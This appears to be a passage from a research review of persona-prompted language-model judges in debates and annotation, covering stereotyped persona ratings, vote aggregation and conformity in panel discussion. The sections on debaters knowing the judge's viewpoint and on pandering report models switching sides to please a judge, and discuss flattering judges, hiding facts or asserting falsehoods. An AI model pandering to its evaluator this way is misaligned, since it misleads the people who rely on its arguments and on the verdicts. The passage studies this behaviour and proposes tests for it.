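| Black minus White, politeness | +0.029 | −0.048 | −0.032 |

The exaggeration and the invented gender difference remain. The reversal for Asian annotators disappears, and tuned models come close to the real gap. But the models now reverse the difference between Black and White annotators. Black annotators rated the emails as more polite than White annotators did, while models with Black profiles rated them as less polite than models with White profiles did.

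A shared shift in ratings also explains why profiles sometimes help. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a judge's rating, the worse the match became (a correlation of −0.93). On politeness, the default ratings were too low, so raising them improved the match (0.75), although only five of the 11 profiles moved the judge in the direction of the group's real difference. Most of the gain on politeness came from correcting an error unrelated to the groups, so the better scores alone don't show that the personas worked.

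Occhipinti and colleagues attribute the errors to stereotype activation, in which naming a group brings up the model's associations with that group instead of the judgments of its members. The offensiveness ratings fit this explanation. Tuned models raised their ratings for Black people, Asian people and women, lowered them for White people and hardly changed them for men, consistent with a stereotype that minorities and women take offence more easily.

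The study covers only English texts, the longest of which are emails. Occhipinti and colleagues left out nonbinary and Hispanic annotators because there were too few, and didn't check whether the probabilities matched what the models would have written. Rating a comment for offensiveness also differs greatly from judging a debate, where a debater who appeals to a group by name might strengthen the stereotype.

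### Is instruction tuning the cause?

The matched pairs suggest that instruction tuning is partly responsible, because profiles improved the base models' average match with every group. To check that this wasn't just a result of the base models' spread-out predictions, Occhipinti and colleagues counted how often a model's most likely rating was also the group's most common one. Profiles still helped 10 of the 11 base models.

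But that check can't rule out a correction shared across profiles. Without a profile, base models overrated offensiveness and were further from the annotators than tuned models were, so they had more room to improve. Nearly every profile lowered their offensiveness ratings, which would bring them closer to any group's ratings. The differences between profiles are more informative. Base models reproduced the gap between Black and White annotators on offensiveness almost exactly and invented a smaller gender gap than tuned models did, but they still reversed the racial gap on politeness. So tuning seems to make exaggeration and invention worse, but at least one reversal existed before tuning.

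The results also depend on the prompt's wording. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the test with an interview format, in which the judge states its own identity ("I am White") before rating the text. In tuned models, the average effect became negative for all 16 groups, including White annotators and men. The harm to minority groups therefore appeared with both prompts, while the benefit to majority groups appeared only with the original one. In base models, the effect stayed positive for every group.

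Training text is another likely source. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) measured how closely eight instruction-tuned models internally associate pairs of concepts, such as "conservative" and "good", when told to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. In Llama 3.1 8B with no persona, whether a word leaned liberal or conservative was almost uncorrelated with whether it leaned good or bad (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words that leaned liberal also tended to lean good (0.75), and under the conservative persona, words that leaned conservative did (0.79).

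Kozlowski and colleagues then trained simple word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the two personas correlated with the differences between the two sets of texts, at 0.64 on average. People who write campaign emails are more partisan than most voters, so a persona that draws on such material would probably exaggerate. The study has no data on real liberals and conservatives, so it can't show whether the personas exaggerate.

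Using a base model doesn't guarantee a good match either. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) had base models answer survey questions as American partisans. With Mistral-Small, the distance from real Democrats' answers was 0.080 when the persona came with a backstory and 0.174 when it came as a series of questions and answers, so the match depended on the form of the persona.

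### Political and religious personas

Political personas can be too partisan even when researchers build them from real people's answers. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built the users of a simulated social network from responses to the 2020 American National Election Studies. The full personas included each respondent's party, vote, and the people and organisations they loved or hated. These personas gave polarised answers to a questionnaire before they had any contact with each other, and on the network they split almost completely by party.

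Michailidis and colleagues then removed the respondent's party, vote, and lists of loves and hates from the persona, but kept the ideology and main political concerns. Ties between the parties rose towards the level of real Twitter networks. Adding non-political interests to the persona did not reduce polarisation. They tentatively suggest that a survey records what people think but not how much they care about it, while a model treats each statement as an instruction to act on. A respondent who hates the National Rifle Association may rarely think about it, but a model judge with that line in its prompt could apply it to a debate about schools. The judge prompts of Rahman and colleagues, which include thirteen beliefs about COVID-19, carry the same risk.

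On other tasks, personas can have little effect. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) gave three models 21 one-attribute personas, including left-wing, right-wing, Muslim and atheist. The models labelled 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech, and picked out the words that justified each label. Yang and colleagues measured agreement between personas with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among religious personas was 0.86 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.83 for Mistral-Medium and 0.63 for Qwen3-32B. Political personas agreed least, at 0.81, 0.57 and 0.52 for the same three models.

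Low agreement doesn't show that the personas are accurate, either here or in the comparison of political camps in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025). Yang and colleagues used posts with no record of who labelled them, so nobody can check the political or religious personas against real people.

One post remarked that white South Africans "still manage to look corporate in their swimming costumes". GPT-OSS labelled it normal when playing a right-winger, offensive when playing a left-winger, and hate speech when playing someone with higher education. When playing someone with no formal education, it labelled the post offensive and explained, "I ain't never been to school much". The voice is a caricature, though real people without schooling might well choose the same label.

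With Mistral and GPT-OSS, the right-wing persona matched the human labels much better than the left-wing one. All three models called too many posts offensive or hateful, and the right-wing persona did so less often. As with politeness, a persona can score better by offsetting a model's general bias, so this result is probably weak evidence about right-wing people.

Yang and colleagues had data on annotators' backgrounds for two milder tasks, commonsense questions and the sentiment of film reviews. They compared 12 personas combining age, gender and ethnicity, such as a 25-year-old Caucasian man, with annotators from six groups. Personas did not significantly improve the models' match with the corresponding group, and Qwen3 often did worse with a persona than without one. The personas agreed almost completely with each other on labels, with an alpha of at least 0.84 for every model.

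On the hate speech task, 11 of the 21 personas made Mistral's labels significantly more accurate, but no persona significantly improved the words any model picked as justification, and several made those choices worse. Organisers who publish a persona judge's reasons alongside its verdict would therefore need to check the two separately.

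## Debates on moral and opinion questions, and arguments tailored to the judge

When a debate has no correct answer, researchers can still measure which side wins, how stable the verdict is when the debaters or their order change, and whether it matches the verdict of real group members who read the same debate.

### Which side wins

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its side. It depends on both the debater's skill and the strength of its position, so a debater who always argues against taking bribes will win often. Carro and colleagues (2025) therefore had each pair of models argue both sides of 145 moral and opinion questions. OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 80% of the debates in which both wrote at the same time.

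When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings, by a margin too large to plausibly be due to chance.

### How stable the verdict is

Carro and colleagues used a single judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and measured how often it picked the same stance on a question when the debaters changed. An even split between stances gives the lowest possible score, 50%. A judge choosing at random would average somewhat more than that, because eight random verdicts usually don't split evenly, so the table includes the random score for comparison.

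| Format | Verdicts per question | Average consistency | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, taking turns | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, writing at the same time | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

In consultancy, the consultants argued for each stance equally often, so a judge that always accepted the consultant's stance would score exactly 50%. The actual judge often rejected it, and Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role.

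Alternatively, one side may have had the better case. Some of the questions are easy, such as whether to joke about a stranger's height in a shop to amuse your friends. The researchers also started with 300 questions and dropped every one where rewording changed any debater's answer, which probably removed many of the hardest dilemmas. They would need the judge's answers from before the debates to separate the two explanations, and they suggest measuring these in future work. Researchers could also pair a strong case for the less favoured stance with a deliberately weak case for the other.

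A judge that ignored the debate entirely would be perfectly consistent, so high consistency doesn't necessarily make a judge good. A good judge's verdict should depend on the arguments but not on their order. Researchers should also check whether judges with opposing personas keep choosing the same stance. If they do, the underlying model's view may be determining the verdicts.

### Whether the verdict matches real group members

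No published study appears to compare persona judges' verdicts on moral or opinion debates with verdicts on the same debates from real members of the groups the personas represent, though a few studies come close.

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used debates from debate.org, a former website where users argued in writing and other users voted. Voters recorded which side they agreed with before and after reading, and some gave details such as their party, religion and income. The researchers gave models a debate and one voter's details, and asked which side that person would agree with afterwards. On abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time. Crowdworkers were right 39.9% of the time on the same task, and guessing at random among "pro", "con" and "tie" would be right 33.3% of the time.

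GPT-4 did almost as well (42.8%) at predicting what voters thought before the debate, without a transcript. The difference is well within the margin of error, so this is little evidence that GPT-4 could tell how a debate would affect a particular person. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the task was to predict someone else's view rather than to judge as that person.

Rescala and colleagues scored individual votes, not group verdicts. Their data would be hard to turn into group verdicts because the 751 votes covered 121 debates, or about six per debate. That is too few to say how Catholics, for example, judged any one debate. Pooling debates on the same topic would give more votes, but the voters would have read different arguments.

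*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), another study of the same website, compares the debaters that models preferred with the winners that human voters chose. The models' preferences depended more on the debaters' politics than the voters' choices did, and the models were most resistant to debaters on the radical right. This is a reason for caution about how models judge political debates, but the study compared them with the website's voters as a whole, not with a group that a persona describes.

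In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. The researchers then gave six models the same comments, along with personas that each contained one participant's demographic details, personality traits, familiarity with the topic and original view.

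Five of the six models showed no significant overall lean. But the six models' average errors for individuals ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess people's original views from the rest of the persona, all six produced final views that differed significantly from the real ones. Leaving out the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. For a new moral question, a persona judge may therefore need the person's existing view on that question, which a demographic profile doesn't provide.

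Pohl and colleagues also asked both the people and the models to rank the comments by how convincing they were. The models' rankings were unrelated to those of the people they imitated, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. The personas tended to agree about which comment was best, while people often disagreed. So even if a panel of personas reproduced a group's final vote, it might do so for different reasons.

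These failures don't seem to be limited to moral questions. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on posts from a Reddit forum where people share an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Each model played the person who had posted and judged whether a reply had changed their view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and did about equally badly on claims of fact, value and policy. They also gave emotional appeals less weight than people did. This could matter in a debate on assisted dying, where much of one side's case is about patients' suffering.

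### When the debaters have the personas

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), Liu, Song and colleagues gave the debaters personas and used no separate judge. They took 131 relationship dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept only those on which human raters had split evenly between blaming the author and blaming the other people involved. Four models rated each dilemma from 1 (the author is to blame) to 5 (the others are). The 500 sampled personas varied in age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Pairs of personas that disagreed then argued for up to five rounds, rating the dilemma again after each turn, and stopped early if their ratings converged.

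Ideology and personality had the strongest effects on the first ratings. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least, and authoritarian-right personas most. Open and agreeable personas assigned less blame, and conscientious ones more. Social class had no significant effect on GPT-4o's ratings.

The same traits affected how the debates ended. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, whose debates also lasted longer. Personas low in openness or agreeableness reached agreement less often, but when they did, they were more likely to agree on their original answer.

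Some of these effects were written into the prompts. The description of a highly open person includes the words "your views are liberal", so the experiment can't separate openness from ideology. The description of a disagreeable person mentions immorality, selfishness and arrogance, which is far more extreme than an ordinary low score on a personality test. Liu and colleagues note that many of their results resemble findings from psychology. But the dataset has no demographic information about the human raters, so nobody can check whether real libertarians or conservatives would have judged these dilemmas as the personas did.

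Using any persona also shifted the ratings. GPT-4o's ratings placed more blame on the author under every kind of persona than with none, while those of Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 placed less blame on the author with personas. The profiles in the annotation study by Occhipinti and colleagues caused a similar shared shift. Reversing the order of the two options also moved Llama's average from 2.71, which mildly blames the author, to 3.05, which is roughly neutral.

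The debaters also became more confident as they argued, whether or not they changed their minds. The typical probability of their chosen rating rose from about 75% at the start to 99% at the end. A persona's growing confidence is therefore poor evidence that an argument convinced it.

### When the debaters know the judge's viewpoint

Carro and colleagues (2025) tested how debaters respond when they expect a judge to hold a particular view. They measured each model's own view on every question, wrote a description of a judge who would probably hold the opposite view, and asked the model which side it would prefer to defend before that judge. In one case the model put duty above retribution, so they described the judge as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice.

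Many models switched sides to suit the judge when the prompt described the judge, but they rarely switched when it didn't. This difference was statistically significant both in debate and in consultancy, where the model has no opponent (p < 0.0001 for each). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

The debaters expected a vindictive judge, but the actual judge had no persona and was instructed to stay analytical and objective. The study therefore tests debaters rather than persona judges, and it can't show whether switching sides would have helped them win over the judge they expected. A follow-up could use the prior-belief judges from the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, which are instructed to rely only on their assigned belief and the debate but may change their minds if the arguments are strong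 enough.

The 2025 debaters won more often when they defended the view they were measured as holding. But a different model that compared pairs of their arguments rated the ones against that view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so may produce more elaborate arguments, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI.

A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' views. The four debaters tended to favour the same moral norms, such as obeying the law over keeping a promise, and a judge with similar training might well do the same. Debaters defending their own view would then win because the judge already agreed with them, even if their arguments were worse. This would also explain why the verdicts were so consistent.

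### Pandering and legitimate persuasion

Organisers of a debate with persona judges have to decide whether to tell the debaters who is judging. The main argument against telling them is that a debater trying to win has a reason to pander. If it knows that the judge is a devout Catholic, it can praise the judge's faith, leave out facts the judge would find uncomfortable, or assert something false that the judge would like to believe. If both debaters do this, the judge learns very little from the debate.

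Tailoring arguments to the judge also causes a problem for panels, because each judge would read a different debate. If a Catholic judge and a secular judge disagree, it might be because the debaters assumed that Catholics and secular people want to hear different things. Stereotypes could then affect the verdict twice, through the debaters and through the judge.

It isn't clear how much models would pander to a judge. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) found that some models seemed to tailor their arguments to a listener's persona, while others used much the same approach for everyone. Pandering might work on persona judges, since *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that ideology or affinity sometimes drove the decisions of simulated jurors with varied profiles. On factual claims, though, Rahman and colleagues' persona judges were no less accurate when debaters knew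 their personas (78.5%) than when they didn't (77.3%).

One defense of tailoring arguments to the judge is that good persuasion has to address what the audience cares about. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) found that human debate audiences' strong prior beliefs had a large influence on how they voted. Suppose a debater wants to convince a Catholic judge that assisted dying is not wrong. The debater could point out that the church already lets dying patients refuse some treatments, and argue that the moral difference between this and assisted dying is smaller than it seems. This argument is aimed at Catholics, but its premise is true and relevant, and the opponent can answer it by explaining why the church thinks the difference matters.

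Hiding the judge's persona from the debaters also has a drawback. They would probably write for a typical reader and talk about personal autonomy, and the Catholic judge might never hear the argument most likely to change a Catholic's mind. The verdict would then be weak evidence of what Catholics would decide after hearing a good case on both sides.

A debater that adapts its arguments to the judge isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. It can legitimately choose which true and relevant points to emphasise, but it is pandering if it changes the facts, hides important ones or relies on flattery. Switching sides to suit the judge is a separate problem, which organisers can prevent by assigning the sides.

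### How to tell them apart

One test for pandering is to have the same model argue the same side for two judges with opposing viewpoints, then compare its factual claims. The model can emphasize different facts for each judge, but it should not contradict itself. If it tells a religious judge that good palliative care greatly reduces requests for euthanasia and tells a secular judge that it makes little difference, it is pandering to at least one of them. Whoever compares the two arguments should also look for important facts that appear in only one.

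Another test is to remove the flattery and references to shared identity from the tailored arguments but keep the reasons. Suppose the "not wrong" side wins 40% of debates before a judge with a Catholic persona when it uses a general argument, and 60% when it uses a tailored one. If it still wins 58% after the edit, the reasons account for most of the gain. If it wins only 42%, the judge was mostly responding to the flattery and references to shared identity. Only one debater should tailor its arguments at a time, because the effects could cancel out if both did.

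Real members of the group should also read the general and tailored versions of the argument. If the tailored version persuades the Catholic persona but not actual Catholics, the debater has probably found a stereotype that the two models share. Researchers could also ask these readers whether the argument addressed their real concerns, and whether they would still accept it after learning that the debater wrote it for Catholics. This is the most informative of the tests but the most expensive. If 60% of a group favours one side, a sample of 100 members gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so detecting a small effect would take several hundred readers per version.

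Organisers could also discourage pandering within the debate itself by showing each debater what its opponent had told other judges, so that the debater could quote any contradictions.

Organisers might also be able to avoid giving the debaters a group label by letting the judge question them, as in the procedure of Rahman and colleagues. A judge with a Catholic persona could ask how assisted dying differs from refusing treatment. The debaters might guess the judge's religion from the question, but they would at least be responding to a specific concern instead of their own idea of what Catholics believe.

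## Combining the verdicts of a panel

A panel of persona judges returns several verdicts, and its organisers have to decide how to turn them into one result. They have five main options:

- In a majority vote, every judge counts once and the side with more votes wins.
- In a confidence-weighted vote, organisers add up the stated confidence of the judges on each side, and the higher total wins.
- In population weighting, they multiply each group's support for a side by the group's share of the population, then add up the results.
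- In a discussion, the judges read one another's reasons before giving a final verdict, sometimes with an instruction to agree.
- Organisers can also report the split and name no winner.

### One debate, three results

Suppose two debaters argue about whether a region's hospitals should offer assisted dying, and three persona judges read the debate. The personas differ in how often they attend religious services. Each judge gives its confidence from 0 to 100. The last column shows the share of each real group that would support the motion after the same debate. All the figures are invented.

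| Persona | Verdict | Confidence | Group's share of population | Real support in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends weekly | Against | 95 | 30% | 10% |
| Attends occasionally | For | 40 | 40% | 60% |
| Never attends | For | 50 | 30% | 80% |

In a majority vote, the motion wins by two to one. In a confidence-weighted vote it loses, because the one judge against it has a confidence of 95 and the two in favour have 90 between them. With population weighting, support is

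0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.51,

so the motion wins again, but only just.

Weighting verdicts by confidence makes sense on factual questions if confident judges are right more often. On a moral question, a confident judge may only have a firmer conviction, so this rule gives extra influence to the groups with the firmest views. Those who care most about a decision arguably should have more influence over it, but the confidence a model reports is a poor measure of how much a group cares.

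Population weighting comes closest to asking everyone, but it requires knowing the level of support within each group, which a single verdict per group doesn't show. Organisers would have to estimate that support from a survey or by asking a model for the split, and a small error can change the result. If support among occasional attenders were 57% instead of 60%, the total would be 49.8% and the motion would lose.

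### Choosing the groups and weights

A majority vote also depends on how organisers divide the population. Suppose they replaced the weekly attender with a practising Catholic, a practising Protestant and a practising Muslim, who all voted against the motion. It would then lose three to two, although nobody in the region had changed their mind. Population weighting avoids this problem because dividing a group also divides its share of the vote.

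Organisers still have to decide whose views the weights should reflect. They could count all adults in the region, or give more weight to the terminally ill, who might use the service, or to the doctors who would provide it. They could also give the three groups equal weight, as some federations do for their member states. In the example, support would then be exactly 50%. Equal weights protect small groups from being outvoted, while weights based on size treat individuals equally. Survey data on the size of each group can't settle which of these aims matters more.

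Organisers who have already seen the verdicts could pick the weights that produce the result they want. They could prevent this by fixing the groups and weights in advance. They could also publish the result under several defensible sets of weights, so that readers can see whether the choice of weights affects it.

### Flattened groups and lopsided panels

Population weighting can badly misstate overall support if organisers use each judge's single verdict in place of its group's level of support. In the example, they would count support as 0% among weekly attenders and 100% in the other two groups. The total would be 0.4 + 0.3, or 70%, so a population that splits 51 to 49 would appear to have a large majority.

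The panel can also pick the wrong side. If real support were 55% among occasional attenders and 60% among those who never attend, both judges would still vote for the motion and the total would still be 70%, even though only 43% of the population would support it.

Calling each judge many times wouldn't reliably solve this, because instruction-tuned models often give the same answer nearly every time.

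### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that classified online comments as toxic or not and made the choice of judges explicit. It predates the current practice of giving personas to general-purpose models. The training data contained 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people. The 17,280 raters also gave details such as their gender, race and politics.

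Most classifiers learn the majority label for each comment, which discards the minority's ratings. Gordon and colleagues instead predicted how every annotator would rate a new comment. They combined a language model that processes the comment with a recommender system, the kind of software that predicts how a particular viewer will rate a film. The system learned from each annotator's own ratings and the ratings of people in the same groups.

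The user specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any background. The system then randomly picks annotators who match, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and returns the median result, along with the share of those juries that would have ruled the other way, so the user can see how close the decision was.

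Another feature finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. In the assisted-dying example, a jury with four seats for each group would average exactly 50% support. Moving one seat from the weekly attenders to those who never attend would raise support to about 56%, and the opposite move would lower it to about 44%. Anyone who saw those figures would know that the seating had decided the result.

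Gordon and colleagues also compared three ways of predicting an individual's rating. A standard classifier that ignored who was rating had an average error of 0.90 points. Adding people's groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the individual's own ratings reduced it to 0.61. Group labels provided less than a third of the total improvement. A persona judge given only a demographic profile resembles the version that used only groups, although the technology is different.

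Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury for a hypothetical platform. The 16 juries that could be analysed had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of annotators. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications, which shows that a jury's composition affects the results but not which classifications were better. Gordon and colleagues argue that developers have a responsibility to decide openly whose views a classifier reflects, because a standard classifier also favours some people's views, but less visibly.

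The system, which takes the median verdict over many juries, needs many ratings from identifiable people, and few debates have such ratings. The median protects against mistakes about a few jurors, but not against a mistake that affects most of them. This weakness is more serious for persona judges because they often all run on the same model.

### How many independent judges a panel has

A panel with many personas may contain few distinct viewpoints, because the same model interprets every persona description. If the model strongly favors one side of a debate, the nurse, farmer and priest personas may all produce verdicts for that side, in different words. In the hate speech study by Yang and colleagues, for instance, religious personas on one model agreed closely with each other on labels.

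A formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of the problem. Suppose n judges have equally variable errors, with variance σ², and every pair of judges has errors that correlate at ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With independent judges, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. The panel is therefore only as reliable as a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is

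n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation ρ of 0.5, seven judges count as 7/4, or 1.75, independent judges, and a hundred count as 100/50.5, or about 2. Adding more judges can never raise this number above 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The first five accounted for 1.96 of those votes.

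The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member (71.8%). Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more accurate judges more weight barely helped, because weighting can't add information that no judge has.

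More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. Ten judges made from five small open models, each with two prompts, counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was over 90% accurate on one set of questions. But their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges.

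It is less clear what makes judges more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt that together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new model added more than a new prompt did. Hossain and colleagues found a similar gap on one dataset but not on another, where judges from the same family were slightly less correlated than judges from different families. None of these panels used personas of different social groups. A persona is part of the prompt, so *SynthAVE* gives some reason to expect that personas on one model would add little, but only a direct test could confirm this.

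A panel with a high effective number of judges isn't necessarily a good one. A hundred judges who flipped coins would count as a hundred, because their errors would be independent, but their verdicts wouldn't represent any viewpoint. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models counted as 3.8 judges, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three strong models (93.3%). The formula measures how much the judges' errors overlap, so organisers also need to know how large the errors are.

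Errors are also hard to define in moral debates. A Catholic judge and a secular judge might correctly give the same verdict because most people in both groups agree, and that agreement shouldn't count against the panel. Organisers would have to compare each judge's verdicts with those of real members of its group on many debates, then check whether the judges tend to get the same debates wrong.

An analysis of a panel's verdicts should treat the number of debates, rather than the number of votes, as the sample size. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges from five small models and repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of responses, with a vote from each judge on every pair. In up to 28% of samples, a test that treated the 1,000 votes as separate observations found a significant difference where a test based on the 100 pairs did not.

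### Voting after a debate

In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and panels of models on debates about science and technology. The claims were factual, so the results measure accuracy, not whether a panel represented anyone. They are still relevant here because the judges began with opposing beliefs and then voted or discussed the debate.

For the human vote, the researchers sorted 216 people after the experiment into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. They counted the answers people gave before any discussion. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The improvement from before to after the debate was statistically significant with both methods. Weighting made little difference, producing the right answer after the debate in 47 groups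 instead of 45.

Arithmetic may explain much of the gain from voting. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is further from 50% than p is. A rise in individual accuracy from 45% to 58% would therefore raise the majority's accuracy from about 43% to 62%. The people in these groups individually improved by 13 percentage points, so this simple model fits the results well. Under this model, voting also makes a group less accurate than its individual members when they are wrong more often than right.

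Human judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the pooled human experiments, 61.3% of all answers after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. Model judges' confidence depended more on the belief the researchers had assigned than on whether the answer was correct. Their confidence was 10.0 points higher when the answer matched the assigned belief, but only 3.5 points higher when it was correct. A judge assigned a false belief was typically less confident when it got the answer right. On a moral question, weighting verdicts by confidence could therefore give more weight to the personas that stick most closely to their prompts.

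The model panels had either three judges, split two to one by assigned belief, or seven, split four to three. The majority held a true belief in half of the panels and a false one in the other half. When every judge was Claude Sonnet 4, majority voting after the debate was right in 53.8% of three-judge panels and 56.3% of seven-judge panels. Confidence-weighted voting was right in 55.3% and 62.1%, respectively. Neither difference between panel sizes was statistically significant. The seven-judge weighted vote was slightly more accurate before the debate, at 63.1%.

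The assigned beliefs mattered more than these averages suggest. Three-judge panels voted correctly 95% of the time when most members had a true belief and 12% of the time when most had a false one. Adding judges was unlikely to make much difference while the beliefs stayed almost evenly split. Whoever assigns the beliefs in a persona panel may also decide its verdict, whatever the debaters argue.

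### What discussion changed

Carro and colleagues also had judges discuss the debate over three rounds. Each model judge stated its main points, replied to the others and then gave a final verdict. Only some panels had to reach a consensus.

Discussion helped mixed panels of seven judges. Their accuracy fell from 61.3% before the debate to 58.3% after it, then rose to 64.3% after the discussion, a net gain of only three points. In uniform panels of seven, where every judge was Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% after the debate to 48.1% after the discussion, but the change was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Mixed panels of three gained less from discussion than mixed panels of seven, and their gain was not significant either.

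The mixed panels differed from the uniform ones both in drawing their judges from five models and in giving each judge a persona with a religion, race, gender, political affiliation and disability status. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the personas. That would take panels that varied only the models or only the personas. The researchers also didn't test mixed panels that voted without discussion.

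Another possible explanation is that judges in mixed panels were less faithful to their assigned beliefs. Judges assigned false beliefs followed them least often in these panels, so more of the models' own knowledge may have entered the discussion. That would help with a question about supersonic aircraft, where the models probably know the answer, but not with one about assisted dying, where each judge is meant to represent its assigned viewpoint.

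The personas were varied, but they weren't a representative sample of any real population. The researchers picked each attribute at random from a short list, so a panel might include a transgender Republican and no ordinary churchgoer.

In uniform panels, judges tended to conform to the majority. In panels of three that didn't need a consensus, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed 53.8% of the time. Accuracy in those panels fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

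In uniform panels of seven, minority judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Those with a true assigned belief gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those with a false belief gave up a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels of seven the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. Something about the mixture made judges more responsive to good arguments or less responsive to the size of the majority, but models and personas are confounded here too.

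Conformity is a particular problem for a panel meant to represent different viewpoints. If a Catholic judge switches sides because two secular judges disagree, the final vote no longer includes a Catholic verdict. Real people also yield to majorities, so some switching might be realistic, but organisers would need to compare the judges with human panels to know how much. They can at least record each judge's verdict before the discussion starts and publish it alongside the final one.

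Discussion didn't improve accuracy among people either. In groups of two to four, accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards, while average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Among people who discussed the debate with two models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

### Discussion without a correct answer

On moral questions, accuracy can't be the aim of a discussion. Ashkinaze and colleagues designed Plurals around a distinction in political theory between democracy as voting and democracy as talking. They describe jury learning as a version of voting and wanted to add talking.

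In Plurals, an "agent" is a language model that may have a persona, a "structure" controls which agents can read one another's answers, and an optional "moderator" summarises the results. If no agent sees another's answer, the structure works like a jury in jury learning. Agents can also respond in sequence, debate in pairs or form a network in which some see more answers than others. The user chooses the instructions for how agents should treat the answers they read. One set follows earlier theories of deliberation, which emphasised rational argument and consensus. Another follows later theories, which also value emotion and accept that people may still disagree after a good discussion.

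These settings can affect the result as much as the weights do in a vote. An agent that answers last has read all the other answers, and an instruction to seek common ground may remove a minority view that a plain count would have kept. A moderator without a persona could bring back the default model's viewpoint when choosing which points to summarise. Organisers can check for these effects by running the same judges under several structures.

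In three randomised experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues used simulated focus groups of liberals or conservatives to write text for that audience. They then asked real members of the audience, recruited online, to choose between this text and text from a single plain prompt. People preferred the focus group's version in 75% of trials. This is good evidence that simulated discussion can help someone write for a particular audience, but it doesn't show that the simulated members would vote as real liberals or conservatives do, because a text can appeal to people without reproducing how they disagree.

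Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Judge*, more directly compared a persona panel's ratings of user interface screenshots with human ratings. The ratings ran from 1 to 5 and covered qualities such as usability and trust. For each design task, five personas rated the screenshots separately and then read each other's ratings and reasons. Each persona had a personality, a background and a set of earlier answers about what it wanted from an interface. Agreeable and anxious personas were instructed to be more open to persuasion.

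The researchers then averaged the revised ratings, giving more weight to personas with more expertise and to those more typical of the interface's users. No persona's weight could be more than twice another's. Across 7,000 screenshots, the panel's scores correlated at 0.92 with the average of five human raters, compared with 0.72 for a single default judge. Averaging the scores from five differently worded prompts without personas gave a correlation of 0.79.

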